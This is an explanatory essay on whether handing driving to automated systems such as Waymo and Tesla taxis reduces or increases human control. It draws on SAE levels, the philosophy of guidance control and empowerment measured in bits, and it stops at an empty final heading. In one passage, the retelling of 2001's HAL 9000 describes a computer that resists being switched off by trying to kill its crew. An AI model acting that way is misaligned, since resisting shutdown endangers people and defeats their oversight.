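# Does handing driving to automated systems reduce or increase human control?

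## What a driver hands over to an automated system

Automated driving uses sensors and software to do some or all of the steering, braking and watching of the road that a human driver would otherwise do. It ranges from cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed, to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. People disagree about whether it leaves them with less control over driving or more, partly because control can belong to different people and cover different things. In its plainest sense, control is the ability to make something behave as one intends.

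Suppose a woman in Los Angeles has two dentist's appointments, a week apart, a little over four miles from her home. That is a typical distance for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose California rides averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). She drives herself to the first appointment. She leaves at half past eight, takes the boulevard instead of the freeway, moves left to pass a stopped bus and brakes when a cyclist wobbles. For the second, she takes a Waymo. She still decides whether and when to go, and she types the address into an app. The software then chooses the route, picks the lane and brakes for the cyclist while she reads her messages.

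In the first week she did all the driving, though she did not set the speed limit or time the traffic lights. In the second she still chose the destination, but only from the addresses Waymo serves. Waymo decided whether its cars could use freeways, and in 2026 it kept them off freeways for more than two months. If the car had stopped because it could not determine how to proceed, a remote worker might have helped it. Hubbard counts 161,824 such stops in California in that quarter, about 4 for every 100 rides. Almost half the miles carried no passenger, so if the stops were spread evenly across the miles, only about 2 stops per 100 rides happened with a rider aboard. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, announced that it had published a best practice for training and assessing such workers (AVSC 2026).

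### Three levels of the driving task

Since 1985, traffic psychologists have divided the task of driving into three levels, which the Dutch psychologist John Michon set out in a paper on models of driver behaviour. These levels are the usual way to sort out what a driver hands over to an automated system. Operational control is control over the pedals and the steering wheel from one fraction of a second to the next. Tactical control is control over manoeuvres that take seconds, such as overtaking, turning, or slipping into a gap. Strategic control is control over the destination, the route, and whether to travel at all.

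The philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) write in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* that the higher levels coordinate and constrain the lower ones. Once the woman has chosen the boulevard, she will not have to merge onto a freeway, and once she has decided to pass the bus, she has little left to decide except how far to turn the wheel. The lower levels also affect the higher ones, though less often. A driver who finds no gap in the next lane misses the exit and needs a new route.

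Lawmakers and engineers divide the task in nearly the same way. Law Insider's *Entire dynamic driving task definition* reproduces a statutory definition that covers operational aspects (steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the vehicle and the road) and tactical ones (responding to events, deciding when to change lanes, turning, signalling). It leaves out strategic aspects such as choosing destinations. SAE International (2016), the engineering body whose vocabulary carmakers and regulators share, also left out "whether, when and where to travel". Under these definitions, a machine that performs the entire driving task has taken over only the operational and tactical levels.

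| | Operational | Tactical | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Adaptive cruise control | System keeps speed and distance; driver steers and watches | Driver | Driver |
| Supervised automation | System steers and brakes; driver watches and must be ready to take over | System, in the more capable products; driver can overrule it | Driver |
| Driverless taxi | System | System | Passenger, within limits that the operator sets |

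The bottom right-hand cell is too simple. A taxi passenger nominally keeps the strategic level, but the operator has already decided much of it. Tesla's Robotaxi, a driverless service in parts of several American cities, carried passengers only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. in early September 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Passengers could not choose to ride home at midnight, or to a home outside the service zone. These limits on "when" and "where" fall outside the legal definition of the driving task, and someone driving her own car faces neither.

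Systems such as cruise control take over some of the driver's tasks but also add new ones. In *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018), the Delft traffic researchers Heikoop and Hagenzieker tried to count what changes hands. They started from a newly licensed European driver, for whom they listed 128 skills, 254 rules of the road and 64 responses to unfamiliar situations, such as a skid. Adaptive cruise control takes over smooth braking behind another car, along with the rules on speed limits and following distance. Lane centring takes over the rule on where to sit within the lane. But the driver must now also remember which tasks are the system's, work alongside it and judge when it is safe to attend to something else. The list of responses to unfamiliar situations therefore gets longer at first. It shrinks only when the system performs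 the whole driving task. By then, the remaining skills are things like checking the tyres and the oil, although the rules on registering and loading the car still apply to its human user. Heikoop and Hagenzieker reached these counts by reading and deduction, without observing any drivers, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

### Who has to watch

SAE International also publishes the best-known scale of automation. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels, starting with Level 0, which is driving without automation. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At both levels the driver has to supervise continually and intervene when needed. At Level 3 the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after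 an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 no human has to take over within the defined conditions, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself wherever a human could drive it.

For questions of control, the contrast on the scale that matters most is between supervised automation, which is Level 2, and driverless operation, which in practice today means Level 4. A Level 2 system steers and brakes, but a human driver must watch and be ready to take over. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has a duty to watch or intervene. Under SAE International's chart for the general public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving when a Level 2 feature is on, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", but not when a Level 4 feature is on, even if you are in the driver's seat.

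These levels assign duties, and SAE International defines each role by the design of the system, regardless of what the person in that role does. In its own example, a driver who stops looking at the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. A Level 2 label therefore means that someone is supposed to be watching the road. Only evidence about drivers can show whether anyone is watching or could intervene in time.

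### How much driving people have already handed over

Driverless taxis have become an ordinary service in some places, mostly in the United States and China. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 2 September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that it had reached 15 by the end of October, with London and Tokyo planned, and that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In California alone, Hubbard's tally from the state regulator's data shows 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo claims more than 270 million miles without a human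 driver up to the end of June.

Tesla's driverless service is far smaller. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), it operates in zones within six metropolitan areas and had covered nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. That is less than a hundredth of Waymo's total. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's rules still require a safety driver in each of its cars. Tesla's Cybercab, which began carrying the public in Austin in September, has no steering wheel or pedals, so its passengers give up operational control and have no physical means of taking it back.

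The Chinese company Baidu runs a comparable service, Apollo Go. IT之家's *百度 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 13.95 亿元，同比扭亏为盈* (2026) reports that it operates in 30 cities worldwide and has completed more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving. That summary is machine-written and gives one of Baidu's revenue figures as a thousand times the amount in the company's own release, Baidu (2026), so its numbers for Apollo Go are rough guidance at best.

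Supervised automation reaches many more private cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, despite its name, requires the driver to supervise it in customers' cars. Tesla reports 1.74 million active subscriptions, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that this figure includes people who bought the system outright. The figure also doesn't measure how often customers switch the system on. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz planned to open early access to a rival product that assists the driver for the whole trip, in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

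A single car may soon offer both kinds of automation. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now aims to let owners use their own cars without supervision from the second quarter of 2027, but only if they add the cars to its Robotaxi fleet and only inside its zones. An owner who accepts would no longer have to watch the driving, but her car would be part of a fleet that Tesla manages.

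### Two opposed answers

On one view, automated driving takes control away from drivers. A passenger in the back of a Waymo cannot slow down because a street feels wrong or swerve around a dog, as a person at the wheel can. She chooses the destination but has to trust the drive itself to software that she did not write and probably could not follow if someone showed it to her.

The opposite view is that handing over driving can increase people's control. Most people drive to arrive on time and unhurt, without hurting anybody else, rather than for the sake of operating a car. If a machine achieves this more dependably than they do, delegation (handing a task to another person or system while keeping some say over whether and how it is done) gives them more control over what they care about. It may also give the public a degree of control over how cars behave that it never had over millions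 of separate drivers.

Michon's levels show where the two views differ. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio restate his idea as a rule that a vehicle is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to that person's plans, manoeuvres or operations. By that rule the woman in the taxi has some control, since the car goes where she told it to go. They think the rule is too weak, because it can count people as in control while they hold "very loose reins" and their general plans pass through processes they neither understand nor govern. Yet they also hold that less human driving can go together with more human control, provided that the car responds to the right intentions of designers, policy-makers and society at large. Both answers therefore have some basis, and more mileage figures will not settle which is right, because much depends on whose control is at stake and on what control is, which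 philosophers define in several ways.

### Whose control, and over what

Individual control is control that one person holds, such as a driver braking for a cyclist or a passenger naming a destination. Collective control is control that a group exercises through a shared procedure, such as a law. Speed limits are an everyday example. A newer one is the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems, which won formal approval in June 2026, according to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026). If Waymo improves its software and a million passengers each have a safer ride, they all benefit, but they have not exercised collective control because they did not decide anything together.

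The other distinction is between local control, which covers a particular task or journey, such as an overtaking manoeuvre or a trip to the dentist, and global control, which covers the system or practice within which such journeys take place. When Waymo took its cars off the freeways, it changed thousands of trips at once, and no passenger could reverse that by asking for a different route. The company also exercises global control when it changes its service area. In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in and around five American cities (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), and people who lived there gained a choice that Waymo had until then withheld.

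These two distinctions are separate. Three friends who vote on where the taxi should take them exercise collective control over something local, and a chief executive who could ground a fleet on her own authority would hold individual control over something global. The woman on her way to the dentist may have lost local control over the braking while the voters of California, including her, gained some say over how every driverless car in the state brakes. It is equally possible that only a company gained that say.

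## What it means to control a car

Drivers spend long stretches doing almost nothing and still count as in control of their cars, so control can't simply mean moving the wheel and pedals. The woman with the dentist's appointments moved them only in the first week, but that doesn't settle whether she had control in the second. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several better definitions, which lead to different conclusions about whether she had control in the taxi.

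### The driver who coasts downhill

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car is rolling downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he does not intervene, perhaps all the way to the bottom. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so "more or less effectively". Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes from this example that a person can be in control of something without actively controlling it.

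Under Frankfurt's test, the driver must be both ready and able to step in. He fails if he falls asleep. He also fails if the brakes and steering stop working, even if he never finds out and the car rolls safely to the bottom of the hill. Two drivers could therefore have identical journeys even though only one of them was guiding his car.

Frankfurt was trying to explain what makes a movement an action. He called behaviour purposive when something is ready to correct it if interference pushes it off course. Much purposive behaviour isn't action. A person's pupils widen in dim light, for example, but the person doesn't widen them. For a movement to be an action, the person has to be guiding it. A driverless taxi that steers against a crosswind behaves purposively, but the passenger doesn't make the adjustments and couldn't take them over.

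But if the app lets the woman change the address during the ride or ask the car to pull over, she is in much the same position towards the trip as Frankfurt's driver is towards his rolling car. She is content with where it is going and leaves it alone, but she could redirect it. She guides the trip but not the braking, because whether she can intervene "more or less effectively" depends on how quickly the car must respond as well as on which buttons she has. A request that takes ten seconds to have any effect is good enough if the car is heading for the wrong neighbourhood, but useless if a cyclist wobbles in front of it.

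The philosopher Al Mele objected in 1997 that the coasting driver couldn't be satisfied with his speed unless he had some desire or intention about it, and that this desire or intention helps cause his coasting. Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that we may credit the driver with an intention to coast, not that we must. The driver may intend just to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't get in the way. The reply also applies to the passenger, who usually has no opinion about lanes. If Di Nucci is right, the lane changes are outside her guidance because she cannot alter them, not because she has no opinion about them.

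### Turning right when left is impossible

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also speak of guidance, but their sense of the word does not require the power to make things go differently. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, starts with an ordinary right turn. He wants to go right, so he signals and turns the wheel, but he could have gone left if he had wanted to. He has what he calls guidance control because he actually guides the car, and regulative control because he also has the power to guide it somewhere else.

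Fischer then supposes that the steering is broken in a way he doesn't know about. If he tried to turn the car any other way, it would still veer right along exactly the same path. He never tries, so the steering works normally and the turn is the same as before. Fischer concludes that he still has guidance control of the car but has lost regulative control. In a note, he replaces the broken steering with an instructor in a driving-school car with dual controls. The instructor would have forced the car to the right if Fischer had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, but never has to do anything, and Fischer steers the car himself.

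Fischer and Ravizza draw the distinction to find out what kind of control moral responsibility requires, and they think guidance control is enough. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) compares the car with John Locke's example of a man who decides, for his own reasons, to stay in a room he doesn't know is locked. The man stays voluntarily, though he could not have left.

More exactly, a person has guidance control over an action if it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism", where "mechanism" means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation. To test for responsiveness, one keeps the mechanism fixed, imagines different reasons, and asks whether the person would act differently. A driver is weakly responsive if she would give up her right turn only for one bizarre incentive, and strongly responsive if she would give it up whenever there was sufficient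 reason. Moderate responsiveness lies between the two. The driver must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, so that she sees a flooded road, a closed road and an ambulance all as reasons to go another way, but she may sometimes fail to act on them. The mechanism must also be her own, which rules out hypnosis and secret manipulation of the brain. In Fischer's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it.

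The instructor's presence doesn't take away this control, because Fischer's test holds fixed the process that actually produced the turn, which was the driver's own deliberation and a working steering wheel. The test leaves out what the instructor would have done.

For events outside the body, such as a car's arrival, Fischer adds a second stage. The bodily movement has to come from a responsive mechanism, and the outcome has to be sensitive to the movement, so that a different movement would have led to a different outcome. The woman in the taxi clearly meets both conditions. She typed the dentist's address for good reasons, and if she had typed her sister's address, the car would have gone there. She therefore has guidance control of her arrival, and she would have it even if Waymo had blocked every other address that morning without her knowledge. The service area would then be like Locke's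 locked room, and she would lack regulative control over where she went, though she would still be going there for her own reasons.

Taken literally, Fischer's condition for consequences also gives her guidance control of the braking, because if she had typed her sister's address, the car would never have met the cyclist and so would not have braked for him. That seems to credit her with far too much control, since once she is on the boulevard nothing she does will change how hard the car brakes. Fischer calls his formula an approximation, and he also holds that responsibility requires knowledge as well as control. She could not have known about the cyclist, so nobody would hold her responsible. But her ignorance only excuses her from blame and doesn't explain what control she was supposed to have had. A theory designed to determine who is responsible may be too coarse to determine how much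 control someone had over a particular movement of a car.

It is unclear whether the car's software counts as the relevant mechanism, because it responds to the cyclist but isn't the woman's own deliberation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes how the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later adapted guidance control to cover such systems. Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people.

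### Who else is guiding the car

Fischer's example of the broken steering follows a pattern from a 1969 paper by Frankfurt. Frankfurt imagined a man named Jones who decides to do something for his own reasons, while another man, Black, stands ready to force the same decision on him if he seems likely to decide otherwise. Black never has to act. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for what he does even though he could not have done otherwise.

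Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this conclusion conflicts with the coasting driver example. If Black took over, Jones could no longer adjust or stop what his own body was doing, so by the 1978 test the action would be Black's and not Jones's. But the Jones example requires that Jones perform the action whether or not Black takes over. The same conflict arises with the car whose steering is broken. Fischer says the driver controls the turn because of how it actually came about. Frankfurt's 1978 test depends instead on what the driver could have done to correct the car, and trying to steer left would have had no effect.

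Di Nucci adds in a footnote that, by the 1978 test, Black seems to take part even when he doesn't intervene, because he still could. If so, a driving instructor with her own brake pedal shares guidance of the car throughout the lesson, even when she doesn't use the pedal. A company employee who watched a driverless taxi and could stop it in time would share its guidance too. An employee who hears about the car only after it has stopped and signaled for help would not, at least until then. On this view, several people can guide one car at once, and one person can gain control without another losing it.

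### Correcting deviations from a goal

Engineers define control more simply, as measuring how far something has strayed from a set goal and acting to reduce the difference. This is feedback control, and its classic example is the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. When the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. Wheeler's *Autonomy* uses the governor to explain what self-government could mean for a machine, namely control over some relevant part of its own activity.

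Cruise control works on the same principle. Take a car set to 60 miles an hour that reaches a hill steep enough to slow it by 10 if nothing reacted. (The figures are invented.) The controller measures the shortfall and opens the throttle in proportion to it. If it adds 4 miles an hour for each mile an hour of shortfall, the car settles where the shortfall $e$ satisfies

$$e = 10 - 4e,$$

which gives a shortfall of 2, so the car climbs at 58. If the controller adds 9 for each mile an hour instead, the shortfall is 1 and the car climbs at 59. Real systems usually also add a correction that grows for as long as any shortfall remains, and this removes the rest. Control in this sense comes in degrees, which one can measure by how much of a disturbance the system cancels.

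A machine can be in control on this account because the description doesn't require intentions, understanding or awareness. Many times a second, the taxi measures its position in the lane, its speed and its distance from the cyclist. It corrects all three without the woman's involvement, and may do so better than she would.

However, this account leaves open where the goal comes from. With cruise control, a person chooses a speed, such as 60, and the controller keeps the car at that speed on the person's behalf. In a taxi, the woman chooses the address, the law sets the speed limit, and Waymo sets the following distance. These goals are nested, much like Michon's levels, from the address down to the steering. An engineer can therefore say without contradiction that the car controls the steering and the woman controls the destination.

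Two points from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, reported by Wheeler, support this reading. First, people control things without controlling every force that acts on them. Wheeler's example is a footballer who scores from a free kick by allowing for the wind, and so controls the shot without controlling the wind. Second, a person can sometimes control a self-controlling thing by controlling the outside factors that lead it, through its own workings, to behave predictably. A typed address is such a factor. Wheeler still counts self-driving cars among the systems to which people are ceding a significant degree of control. The two claims are compatible, because the woman can direct the car from her front door to the dentist's while ceding control of everything that happens on the way.

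Feedback requires someone to notice the error. Suppose a passenger selects the wrong branch of her dental practice by mistake. The car detects no error, because it is driving to the destination she entered. Only she can notice the mistake, and only if she pays attention to where the car is going. If she sleeps through the ride, engineers would call her part in the trip open-loop control, because she sets the destination once and makes no corrections.

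### Measuring control in bits

The tests of control so far have been pass-or-fail, except for the engineer's measure of cancelled disturbances. In *Keep Your Options Open*, the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) propose a numerical measure called empowerment, which they developed for organisms and robots. It is essentially a count of the options that are both available and visible to an organism. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines the measure as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later.

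Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the person's choice is the message, the car and the road are the line, and the place where she ends up is what comes out at the other end. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula for a single step:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S; A)$$

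$A$ is the action, $S$ is what the agent senses afterwards, and $I$ is the mutual information between them, which is how much someone could learn about $A$ by seeing only $S$. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its action. The unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a perfectly reliable choice between two things. An agent whose actions do nothing has zero bits, and one with perfect control over which of $N$ distinguishable states comes about has $\log_2 N$ (*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, 2026).

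An invented example shows how it works. A hospital has four car parks. A visitor who can't read the local signs drives herself, and 70% of the time she ends up in the one she meant. Otherwise she ends up in one of the other three, each equally often. With $N$ options, a probability $p$ of getting the intended one, and errors spread evenly over the rest, the capacity is

$$C = \log_2 N + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{N-1}.$$

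The first term is the control she would have if it were perfect. The other two, which are negative, subtract the uncertainty about what she wanted that remains after seeing where she parked. For the visitor, the first term is 2 bits and the other two subtract about 1.36 bits, which leaves her with about 0.64 bits of control.

| Invented case | Options | Carried out correctly | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
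| Visitor drives herself | 4 | 70% | 0.64 |
| Taxi that serves two of the car parks | 2 | 99% | 0.92 |
| Taxi that serves all four | 4 | 90% | 1.37 |

By this measure, the visitor gains control by taking either taxi, even the one that halves her options, because she can reliably reach the car parks that remain. A local who drives herself and reaches the right car park 90% of the time starts at 1.37 bits and falls to 0.92 if she switches to the two-option taxi. Two options can never give more than 1 bit, however reliable the taxi, so anyone who can reach the right one of four car parks more than about 81% of the time loses control by switching to it. Delegation can therefore raise or lower a person's control on this measure, depending on how well she drove herself and how much choice the service leaves her.

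The formula takes the maximum over possible choices, so it measures what a person could bring about and ignores what she usually does. Someone who parks in the same place every day transmits no information by her choice, but her empowerment is as high as ever, like that of Frankfurt's coasting driver. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same point about its own version, in which the maximising behaviour is used only to score the situation, not to predict what the human will do. That version also lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far, whereas the original formula fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. The difference matters for a passenger who can change her mind halfway.

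Some evidence suggests that the measure captures something people care about. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. But the finding may not apply to a passenger answering her messages because, unlike them, she isn't trying to control anything.

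The number also depends on what counts as the outcome. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a mathematical "sensor" to pick out the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, and the capacity covers only those. Suppose a perfect driver and a perfect taxi can both reach all four car parks. If only the car park counts, the driver and the passenger have 2 bits each. If the outcome also includes which of two lanes the car arrives in, and the driver can choose freely, she has 3 bits and the passenger still has 2. People who disagree about whether automation takes control away can therefore each get the answer they expect by choosing whether to count lanes, and the formula can't settle which of them is right.

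The formula also has no term for what the person wants. Suppose a taxi has two possible destinations and always goes to the one the passenger didn't ask for. By the formula she has a full bit of control, because once she has learned the pattern she can ask for the opposite of what she wants. Until then, the car doesn't do what she intends, so she doesn't control it in the ordinary sense. A cabin lamp with sixteen colours would give her 4 bits, twice as much as a perfectly reliable choice among four destinations, although nobody would trade the destinations for the lamp. The result is also the same whether the passenger, the company or a city council drew up the list of options.

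### Where the accounts disagree about the passenger

| Account | The braking for the cyclist | The trip to the dentist's |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's guidance | Not hers, because she can't step in fast enough | Hers, if she is ready and able to redirect or stop the car |
| Guidance control | Hers only in the thin sense that another address would have avoided it | Hers |
| Regulative control | None once she is aboard | Hers, among the addresses that the company serves |
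| Feedback | The car's | The car keeps to the route; she sets the goal and can correct it if she notices an error |
| Empowerment | Close to zero bits once she is aboard | More bits for more addresses and for more reliable trips |

A woman who gives a driverless car an address does not control its braking in any sense that a driver would recognise. Whether she controls the trip depends on the definition of control. Suppose the function for stopping or redirecting the car failed before she got in, but she never tries it and arrives on time, unaware of the fault. By Frankfurt's test, she did not guide the trip, because she was in no position to intervene. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she had guidance control, because she chose the address for her own reasons and the car went there because she chose it, but she lost regulative control when the doors closed. An engineer would say that the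 steering and braking worked perfectly but that her own control loop was open, because she could not correct the car's course in response to what she saw. Her empowerment was unaffected for the choice of address but zero for choices made during the ride.

Much of this disagreement arises because the accounts were designed for different purposes. Guidance control is meant for judging whether someone can fairly be held responsible for what happened, and for that purpose it makes sense to ignore a button that nobody pressed. But the button matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to get into the car, because she can't know in advance that she won't need it. If control is the capacity to make the car behave as one intends, a button that doesn't work reduces it, and on this point Frankfurt's test fits the meaning of the word better than guidance control does.

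But Frankfurt's test also leaves out how reliably the car takes the passenger to the right place. Suppose a software update raises the share of trips that end at the right one of four destinations from 90% to 99%. The passenger's empowerment rises from 1.37 to about 1.90 bits, but her ability to intervene stays the same. If the company removed the stop button in the same update, two people could agree about everything the car would do and still disagree about whether the passenger had gained or lost control.

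## The argument that delegation increases control

Some philosophers think that a passenger can gain control by letting a machine do the driving. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) defend the general idea behind this view, arguing that we have no reason in principle to fear machines just because we lack direct control, the kind a person exercises by consciously doing a task herself. They begin with HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which runs a spaceship faster and more reliably than its crew could. When HAL malfunctions and the crew decide to switch it off, it tries to keep control of the ship and kill them. The crew had handed over most of the work long before, and the malfunction became deadly because they could not take it back.

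### The argument in steps

1. Control is a capacity, the ability to make something behave as one intends. Controlling is an activity, such as steering, braking or watching the road.
2. A person can have the capacity without doing the activity, and can do the activity without having the capacity.
3. So a person who stops controlling something does not thereby lose control of it.
4. This holds when she hands the activity to her own habits, and it also holds when she hands it to a machine, provided that she keeps overall control of the machine.
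5. So handing the activity to a machine need not leave her with less control (the weaker claim).
6. If the machine does the task better than she would, handing it over may leave her with more control (the stronger claim).

Tennis illustrates the difference between control and controlling. A beginner has to look at her racket to hit the ball. With practice she gets better at hitting it and no longer needs to look. As Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio put it, "more control, then, results in less controlling". Someone who can't play won't control the shot, however hard he concentrates on the ball and his arm. A guard who watches the entrance of a bank all night while thieves break in from underneath is also controlling something he has no control over. People may disagree about how to describe the guard, but the argument depends only on the claim that someone can have control without controlling.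 Frankfurt's example of a coasting driver supports that claim.

The guard is still a useful comparison for someone who supervises an automated car with his eyes on the road and his hands near the wheel, because trouble may come faster than he can react. He works at controlling the car for the whole trip but may have very little control over it, whereas the woman in the taxi decides where the car ends up without driving it.

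Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio extend the argument from habits to machines using their department's corridor lights, which come on when someone walks in. In their view, the staff have outsourced the work of controlling the lights but kept control of them. The staff may even have gained some control, because the department can manage its energy use better now that lazy or forgetful people no longer waste electricity.

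Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio argue that bodies malfunction as machines do, perhaps less predictably than machines that people designed. They are replying to the objection that a person knows her own body in a way that she will never know a machine, and that a forehand can't go wrong as a drone can. People also often don't know what causes their actions. They make Freudian slips, and in some experiments people who had read words related to old age walked more slowly without knowing why. Other researchers have questioned whether such experiments can be repeated, so the two philosophers rely little on them. It is also unclear where the body ends for Neil Harbisson, an artist who has an antenna implanted in his skull that turns colours into sounds.

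These replies show that a person's habits can be as opaque to her as a machine, but not that she can take over from both equally easily. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whom Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio quote, observed that adults walk along pavements without minding their steps, while a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark thinks about what he is doing. Drivers likewise start paying attention when the road freezes, but a passenger in a Cybercab can't take over however closely she pays attention, because it has no steering wheel. Waymo can also change overnight how all its cars overtake, whereas nobody can change a tennis player's forehand that quickly. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio can accept both differences, because both concern overall control, which their argument already requires people to keep. But then the argument's implications for a particular machine depend almost entirely on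 whether people have kept overall control of it.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio want to calm a fear, and either the weaker or the stronger claim would do that, but for driving it matters which one is true. The weaker claim implies only that the passenger may have lost nothing. Only the stronger claim would show that she has gained control, and it requires the machine to be better at the task than she is. That is easy to believe about corridor lights, but for cars it takes evidence on crashes and arrivals, and the fact that people have handed over the driving is not such evidence. The two philosophers note that a department might automate its lights because of commercial pressure. Ricci (2020), in *A Political Science Manifesto for the Age of Populism*, made a similar complaint about driverless cars, which he said the wealthiest technology and car companies were developing with "little or no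 popular demand". That is out of date now that so many people pay for Waymo rides, but their paying shows only that they preferred the ride to their alternatives that day.

Tennis also differs from taxis in that the player gains control by becoming more skilled, while the passenger gains a better means of getting around and may be as bad a driver as ever. That still adds to what the passenger can do, just as a ladder lets someone reach a higher shelf without making her any taller.

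### Keeping overall control

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that exact criteria for control are hard to establish and may vary with the setting. They think that belonging to a body that can reverse the decision is enough to give the staff control of the lights. The department voted for automatic lights at one meeting and could vote to remove them at another. If the university's administrators had installed the same lights and the staff had no influence on the decision, the staff would not control the lights, even if they liked them and the lights served their purposes.

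A stricter critic might demand a switch that returns the lights to manual operation. In reply, the two philosophers imagine a visitor who recommends a system that uses even less energy. The staff could hardly tell her that they had no say in the matter just because the corridor had no off switch. If her reasons were good, they would have to offer to raise her suggestion at the next meeting. A footnote adds that this intuition depends partly on the staff using the lights and being happy with them.

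Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio hold that a political leader who helped to approve the use of autonomous military drones no longer controls them if they have no shut-down button. She may still be responsible for what the drones do, because people can be responsible for events beyond their control, for example if they controlled something that they could reasonably have expected to lead to those events.

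The drones and the lights seem to differ in how much time people have to correct a mistake. If the lights go wrong, they waste some electricity until the department next meets, but if a drone picks the wrong target, people die before anyone can meet to discuss it. A procedure for reversing a decision gives people control over a system's harmful effects only if it works before the harm is done.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio also describe two risks that make direct control preferable. A routine running without conscious attention may conflict with a person's general goals, and outsiders may take over the routine and direct it against her interests. They illustrate how badly a loss of conscious control can turn out with the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while asleep. A jury acquitted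 him. His driving habits were good enough to get him there, but for a purpose he did not have when awake.

### What the conditions require of a car

A car moving through traffic is like the drone, because a mistake can kill someone within seconds. The decision to allow driverless cars in a city is more like the decision about the lights, because a council or regulator has time to reconsider it. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) also discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons together, to clarify when their programmers are criminally responsible.

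An owner who chooses to use supervised automation in her own car can easily reverse that decision. She can switch the system off in the middle of a trip or stop using it altogether. Unlike the political leader, she can also intervene directly by braking, though this helps only if she notices the danger in time.

The taxi passenger can reverse only her own decision to travel by taxi. She can drive herself next week, but she takes no part in Waymo's decision about how much room its cars should leave a cyclist. By the reasoning about the administrators' lights, she therefore doesn't control that distance, even if she approves of it. The cyclist has even less control, because he never ordered the taxi and can't cancel it. Any say they have is as citizens, through the authorities that license the cars.

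Drivers' habits often conflict with their goals. Someone who means to stop at the pharmacy on the way home may drive straight home out of habit. An automated taxi given the pharmacy's address would stop there, but its routines can also conflict with a passenger's goals. If she has chest pains on the way to the dentist, the car will keep going to the dentist unless she has a quick way to tell it, or a person at the company, that she needs a hospital. The case for direct control is therefore strongest where a person's goals may change during the trip and the software can't detect the change.

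A driver may be as helpless as a passenger when outsiders hack a car, so the risk of hacking may not be a good reason to keep a human at the wheel. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek hacked a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and disabled its transmission. He pressed the accelerator, but the car kept slowing down. Having direct control didn't help him much because the hackers could reach the same machinery. Against that kind of attack, a driver or a passenger needs some way to stop the car that outsiders can't disable.

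It isn't always clear who counts as an outsider. The taxi passenger has deliberately handed the driving to a company, which may later change the software for its own reasons. If the change worked against her, she would face the danger Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe, even though nobody had hacked the car.

### The control paradox

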